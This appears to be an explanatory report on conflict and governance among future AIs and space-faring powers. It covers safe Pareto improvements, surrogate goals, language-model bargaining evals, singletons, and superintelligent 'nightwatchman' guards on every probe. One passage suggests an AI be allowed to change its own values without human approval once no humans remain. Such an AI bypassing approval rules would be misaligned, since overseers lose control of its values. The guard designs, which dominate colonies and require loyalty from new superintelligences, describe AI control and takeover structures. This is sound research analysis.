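AIs that can't always avoid conflict might still agree to make it harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on this idea grew partly out of Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) began the formal theory. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that is certain to leave none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

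In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative, who can send the army to demand the desert or hold back. If both send armies, a devastating war follows and each country gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. In the natural equilibrium of this game, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, because at that rate demanding and holding back have the same expected value. War breaks out one time in sixteen.

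The parliaments now agree that neither country will raise an army. Each representative can either send the country's leader to claim the desert or keep the leader at home. If both leaders turn up, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the parliaments order their representatives to act as if that result were as bad as the war.

| What the representatives choose | Chance | True value with armies | True value with leaders | Value the representatives use |
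| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | 1/16 | −3 each | 1 each | −3 each |
| One demands | 6/16 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 9/16 | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Nothing has changed for the representatives, so they should demand exactly as often as before. But the countries no longer risk disaster, and the average result for each rises from 0.75 to 1. The agreement also works if the representatives are much more aggressive, and nobody has to predict how they will play or decide who deserves the desert. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone could be invaded. Two countries as alike as these could do just as well by agreeing that both will hold back. The method is more useful when the sides are unequal and can't agree on a fair result.

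The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two precedents: single combat and counting coup, in which warriors of the North American Plains won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It describes two similar arrangements for AIs. In one, the parties agree to honor the outcome of a simulated war if bargaining fails. In the other, called a surrogate goal, an AI builds a successor that also dislikes something harmless. Suppose Alice wants to threaten the successor of an AI named Bob. If the successor hated piles of blue cubes slightly more than it hated cruelty to animals, and gave in to threats about cubes just as readily, Alice would do better to threaten to make cubes. If she carried out the threat, she would make some cubes and no animals would suffer.

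Substitutes that both sides can check afterwards may be easier to trust than promises hidden in code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements to give up particular actions, and token games whose results settle a real dispute, such as one over a seaway. An outsider can see whether each side kept its word, but somebody still has to enforce the agreement.

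The harder problem is that people who expect conflict to be harmless may demand more. The Center gives the example of an AI that demands 60% whether or not its rival joins the scheme, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. In that case, the scheme makes real war more likely with any rival that stays out. Rivals might also insist on different substitutes for war, and would then have to bargain over which one to use.

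*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues, gives conditions under which each party would choose to join the same scheme. The scheme limits the damage so that nobody ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The proof needs assumptions about what each side believes its rivals would do if they stayed out, and the Center says it wants to relax or better understand them. Oesterheld himself has also pointed out that showing a scheme beats the usual way of bargaining doesn't show that the parties should prefer it to every other strategy.

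### Evidence from existing AI systems

In a 2017 experiment by Mike Lewis and colleagues, cited by DiGiovanni and Clifton, AI agents negotiated with people while each side had private information. An agent trained by trial and error to get better deals reached agreement less often than one that only imitated human negotiators. Training an AI to win concessions can therefore make it a stubborn bargainer. But the agents were simple by today's standards, and neither side could inspect the other or make binding commitments.

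Tests of how language models handle binding commitments are at an early stage. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported, on evidence it called anecdotal, that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background. It plans to look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, turn down a good scheme because they misunderstand the other side's incentives, or are overconfident about open questions. The tests would begin with ordinary chats, then move to AI agents that negotiate through subordinates, and finally to simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni 2026) describes how to run the tests and what should count as a clear mistake.

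Clear mistakes in these tests would show that a model can be good at many other things and still bargain badly, but not how often a far more capable system would make such mistakes. The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and says it is unsure how well the results would apply to later AIs. A model in a test also has nothing real to lose. Today's systems can't prove to each other what their code will do or reliably bind their successors, so the tests measure their judgment without the abilities that both the hopes and the fears depend on.

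Early mistakes could still matter if they limit what later AIs can do. The Center imagines developers who, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot ask for approval.

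## Would a single authority remove the waste?

Promises between AIs can end a dispute only if each side can verify the other's promise. An authority strong enough to overrule everyone would not need its subjects to trust one another. It could forbid them to arm, divide the unclaimed stars among them, and perhaps keep the peace with far fewer resources than rivals would put into weapons. But it would have to act across millions of light-years, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

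### What a singleton is

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. A singleton doesn't need a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people obey the code and can detect cheats, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, and the code could coordinate the whole civilization.

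An authority is a singleton if no one within reach could defy it. People living under one could still pursue very different goals, as citizens of a democracy do. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to interfere. Several singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another, as galaxy groups eventually will be.

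Rivals arm because nobody can enforce a promise to stop, which a single authority, or "singleton", could do. Bostrom argues that it could also keep a race to settle space from wasting the resources the racers want. It would still need defenses against any aliens outside its control.

Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have kept growing, from bands to states to international organizations. This trend is weak evidence about space, because no government on Earth has faced communication delays of millions of years.

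### Punishment that arrives too late

Suppose an authority in the Milky Way forbids a weapon and a colony in Andromeda starts to build one. The news takes 2.5 million years to arrive, and a fleet traveling at 90% of the speed of light needs another 2.8 million years to get there. In general, an authority *D* light-years away whose fleet flies at a fraction *v* of the speed of light arrives

*D*(1 + 1/*v*)

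years after the offense.

Delay matters even between neighboring stars. If a 1,000-ton self-replicating seed doubled in mass every year, a fleet traveling at 90% of light speed would have to start within about 29 light-years to stop it before it matched the Earth's mass. Punishment is useless against a weapon such as vacuum decay, whatever the distance.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to prevent offenses instead of punishing them. Forethought grants that defense may take so few resources that every star or galaxy could govern itself without fear of conquest, but argues that a single rogue colony could still harm everyone else in three ways.

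- It could race to grab unclaimed resources and burn many of them on the way. Forethought says it is unclear how large this waste would be, because nobody knows whether settlers could quickly harvest most of a star's energy.
- It could trigger a disaster that spreads to everyone. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that there is about a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered deliberately, which is lower than the 40% that the commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave.
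- It could create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, and cheap defense would protect it from anyone who wanted to intervene.

Forethought expects some colonies to go wrong because there would be so many. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a place of mass torture, about 20,000 would.

### A guard on every ship

The proposed remedy comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard. Forethought calls it a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property.

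1. Before anyone leaves, people agree on a short code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Launches might have to wait until they have thought this through.
2. In each new colony, the guard stays stronger than everyone else. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere.
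3. It lets no ship leave for another star without a copy of itself, and it stops launches that break the rules against racing.
4. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves. If two colonies want to trade, they can ask their guards to enforce the contract, so Earl could rely on a guard in Andromeda to check that Andy was keeping his side. The guards might also collect taxes for shared projects such as defense against aliens.

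This would be a singleton with no seat of government. Forethought wants the code to change when people vote to change it or discover a new danger, but distance makes that slow. Sending a proposal from the Milky Way to Andromeda, getting the votes back and announcing the result would take 7.5 million years, and the most distant colonies would eventually receive no messages. Forethought doesn't expect many updates from new science, because it thinks people would understand the physical dangers before they left.

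Forethought doesn't estimate what the guards would use. This report's own estimate uses the ratio formula for contests. When *t* is 1, a guard needs 99 times the rebels' arms for a 99% chance of defeating them. If colonists could secretly divert one part in 10,000 of their output to weapons, the guard would need about 1% of the colony's output. If they could hide ten times as much, it would need about 10%. When *t* is 2, the guard needs only about ten times the rebels' arms, so it would need about 0.1% of output in the first case and 1% in the second. Good surveillance therefore saves far more than bigger arsenals do, but it leaves the colonists with less privacy.

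### How reliable would the guards have to be?

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. With one guard at each of 10²² stars, keeping that number at 0.01 would require each guard to have at most a 10⁻²⁴ chance of ever failing. Four guards per star, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, would reach that level if they failed independently and any one of them could do the job alone.

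Identical guards would share any bug, and each would hold overwhelming power over its colony. Forethought suggests building guards to different designs that enforce the same rules, but this raises the chance that at least one design is flawed. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. Using one design everywhere gives a 1% chance that every colony loses its protection, while spreading ten designs over different colonies gives a 9.6% chance that some do. If an unguarded colony can only ruin itself, the expected loss is the same in both cases, but if it can destroy everyone, using ten designs is almost ten times as dangerous.

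The code is also hard to write. The supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that an advanced AI may need to reflect seriously to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. A code that is too broad and hard to change could block moral progress, but rogue colonists will find ways around one that is too narrow.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once galaxies can no longer reach one another. Most lives might come after that, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But galaxies in the same group never lose contact, so a disaster that started in Andromeda could still destroy the whole Local Group. There would also be nothing to prevent mass suffering after the guards had gone.

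### Treaties, designed settlers and cheap defense

A treaty could give each power its own region of space before anyone leaves. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recommends deciding early how to allocate property in space and restrict weapons there. If everyone signed and nobody cheated, nobody would gain by rushing to the stars, because they would already have owners.

Some communities have enforced this kind of division without a ruler. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a Turkish fishing village studied by the economist Elinor Ostrom. The fishers divided the water into numbered zones, and each moved over one zone every day. Anyone who fished in the wrong zone got in the way of the person whose turn it was, so cheating was easy to notice.

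The owner of a distant galaxy would have no such advantage. By the time its settlers arrived, a trespasser might have been building defenses for a million years. The treaty would therefore need enforcers that traveled with the settlers. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which two countries could build all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty between them. These AIs would be guards with fewer rules, and each country could inspect the other's AIs to check that they would obey the treaty.

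Another option is to control what kind of settlers leave. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need limits on competition, which could include bans on creating beings with locust-like values and on some kinds of reproduction or military growth. He finds these measures frightening because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation, and he isn't sure they are possible.

Such settlers might need no police. MacAskill points out that a ruler who could choose the preferences of new beings would not have to watch them, because they would never want to rebel. But a generation designed to agree with its makers can't correct their errors. He suggests that moral progress may depend on new minds growing up without too much pressure to share older minds' views. A single successor built to serve two rivals would carry the same risk.

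Powers could instead stay independent and rely on cheap defense. Assadi lists this, a world government, and strong cooperation among states as the only three ways to avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives farming as a past example of such competition. On one popular account, farming gave people a worse life than hunting and gathering but spread anyway, because farmers multiplied faster and could win wars.

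Assadi thinks that any one of the three could prevent an evolutionary future, though none is certain to, and that such a future is unavoidable if all three fail. Its probability is therefore at least the chance that all three fail. With made-up failure chances of 70%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 21%.

Even if defense took few resources, that alone would probably not remove the waste, because powers would still race for unclaimed stars. One of Assadi's own examples is a wave of settlement in which the groups that most want to copy themselves claim a growing share of the frontier.

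| Arrangement | The rush to settle | War | Arms | Safe but inefficient living | What it takes to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A guard on every ship | Mostly removed | Removed while the guards work | Replaced by the guards' own | Mostly removed, if people trust the guards | Perhaps 0.1% to 10% of output, and much privacy |
| A treaty dividing territory | Mostly removed, if everyone signs | Less likely | Remains, unless the treaty also covers weapons | Remains | Little, apart from inspection |
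| Limits on settlers' designs | Removed, if values never drift | Removed, if values never drift | Removed, if values never drift | Removed, if values never drift | Almost no resources, but much variety |
| Independent powers with cheap defense | Remains | Mostly removed | A small share, forever | Remains | The defensive overhead itself |

Settlers who trust a single authority's guards may live densely around their stars, but they would be easy targets if one guard failed. A cautious authority might therefore keep some of the scattered habitats that independent powers would need, and so save less.

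### Who keeps the galaxies?

Without an authority that can reallocate territory, the first division of the stars might last forever. MacAskill argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could hold them indefinitely. If the first to arrive owns a system, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will stay powerful. If someone auctions the stars, the richest can turn their wealth into permanent control. A carefully designed procedure could also make a mistake permanent.

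Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think these worries leave out trade, because markets move resources to the people who value them most, whoever owned them first. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its industry today. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized private holdings, even if the first finders keep them, to common ownership, which gives nobody much reason to develop the stars. They also oppose dividing the stars into tiny shares, because a few holdouts could then block any large project.

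Trade can change who uses a galaxy, but the buyer has to pay for it. If one group starts with 90 of 100 galaxies and sells 40, it still has 50 galaxies and whatever it received for the 40 it sold. MacAskill accepts that owners would trade and give away star systems, but still expects the first allocation to strongly shape the final one.

Goldstein and Salib also rely on democratic governments to tax the rich and break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. No government could do this to a galaxy it couldn't invade, so their remedy would need enforcers in place before the settlers left. They imagine layers of federation, with looser rules in the layers that cover more territory, which at least suits the delays over longer distances.

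*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an online post from July 2026, objects to letting people sell their claims to galaxies. After the Soviet Union fell, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The post proposes either shares that nobody can sell or a gradual release of territory, in which people would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and decide later about each shell beyond that. One reader replied that people could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds. Somebody would also have to keep settlers out of the undivided shells.

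All of this assumes that legal titles would still be honored. The forum post *On owning galaxies* argues that it is unimaginative to expect property rights to survive superintelligence. If the post is right, force would decide the first allocation, which would make an early agreement both more valuable and harder to keep.

### The danger of getting it wrong

When a country adopts a ruinous system today, Bostrom notes, outsiders limit the damage. Other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, inventions may arrive from abroad, and the example of better societies may inspire reform. A singleton, his term for a single authority at the highest level, would have no outsiders to limit the damage if it adopted such a system. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep many different societies within it to reduce this danger. He also warns that some singletons would lose much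 of what they saved to extra bureaucracy.

MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, so their rule would probably be worse than an average person's. Advanced AI would also remove some of the old limits on tyrants. He imagines Stalin living on as a computer program, with a copy of himself in every post in the police, the army and the Politburo.

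Even a temporary government could become permanent. MacAskill gives the example of leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. After 27 doublings, the next term would last more than a billion years. If each extension had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 27 succeeded would be about 76%.

Limits on an authority's term might help if its founders built them in early. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them. Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements began after five years, and the agreements came into force four years later. But unlike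 Intelsat, which could not have ignored its members, a single authority could ignore an expiry date unless something inside it enforced the date.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested testing institutions at a small scale first. People would receive ten times their current resources, see what went wrong, and then take the next tenfold step. About seven more steps would bring them to their share of the Sun's output, and by then they would have found many failures while everyone still lived close enough together to fix them.

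Creating the authority could start a war. Assadi distinguishes voluntary union from conquest. The American states peacefully replaced a weak confederation with a stronger federal government, though it took a civil war to settle whether a state could leave. Conquest becomes easier if one alliance grows far richer than the rest or finds a reliable way to block nuclear missiles. By Powell's condition, rivals who expected such a shift might do better to attack first. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, each followed a world war.

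### When is an authority worth the risk?

Suppose independent powers would lose a share *h* of the endowment's value to conflict. An authority would prevent that loss but use a share *r* for its own running. With probability *p* it would turn out bad and lose *L* times the value that a good one would have achieved, where *L* is 1 if a bad authority produces nothing of value and 2 if it is as bad as a good one is good. For someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity, the authority is worth having if

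*p* < (*h* − *r*) / (*L*(1 − *r*)).

The table gives the highest acceptable chance of a bad authority when *r* is 1%. The last column covers the case where independent powers also lose 10% of the remaining value to their own bad rulers.

| Loss to conflict without an authority | Bad authority worth nothing | Bad authority as bad as a good one is good | Bad authority worth nothing, and independent powers also have bad rulers |
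| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% (the world's military share today) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 49% | 25% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 91% |

A single authority could be worth having even if it were quite likely to fail, provided that conflict would otherwise use half or more of all resources. If conflict would use only the share that armies use today, even a small chance of tyranny outweighs the saving.

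The last column matters because independent powers can become tyrannies too. If each of a hundred powers had a 10% chance of going bad and nobody could help, about ten would on average, and the expected loss would equal that from a single authority with the same 10% chance. For someone who values resources in proportion to their amount, a single authority is worse only if it is more likely to go bad or if outsiders could have rescued the bad powers. Rescue between galaxies would be rare because defenders could keep out armies using few resources and few refugees could escape, though ideas could still travel by radio.

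For someone whose value levels off as resources grow, a single authority is a much worse gamble than several independent powers. With the curve *x*/(*x* + 0.01), where *x* is the share of resources kept, a 10% chance that one authority loses everything reduces expected value by 10%. If ten independent powers each have a 10% chance of losing their share, expected value falls by only about 0.1%.

Trying to create the authority could also cause a war. Suppose conflict would otherwise waste 10% of the future's value, while the authority would use 1% and have a 5% chance of making the future worthless. It is then worth creating only if the attempt has less than about a 4% chance of causing a war that destroys everything. If conflict would waste only 2.5%, the authority isn't worth creating even if everyone agrees to it peacefully.
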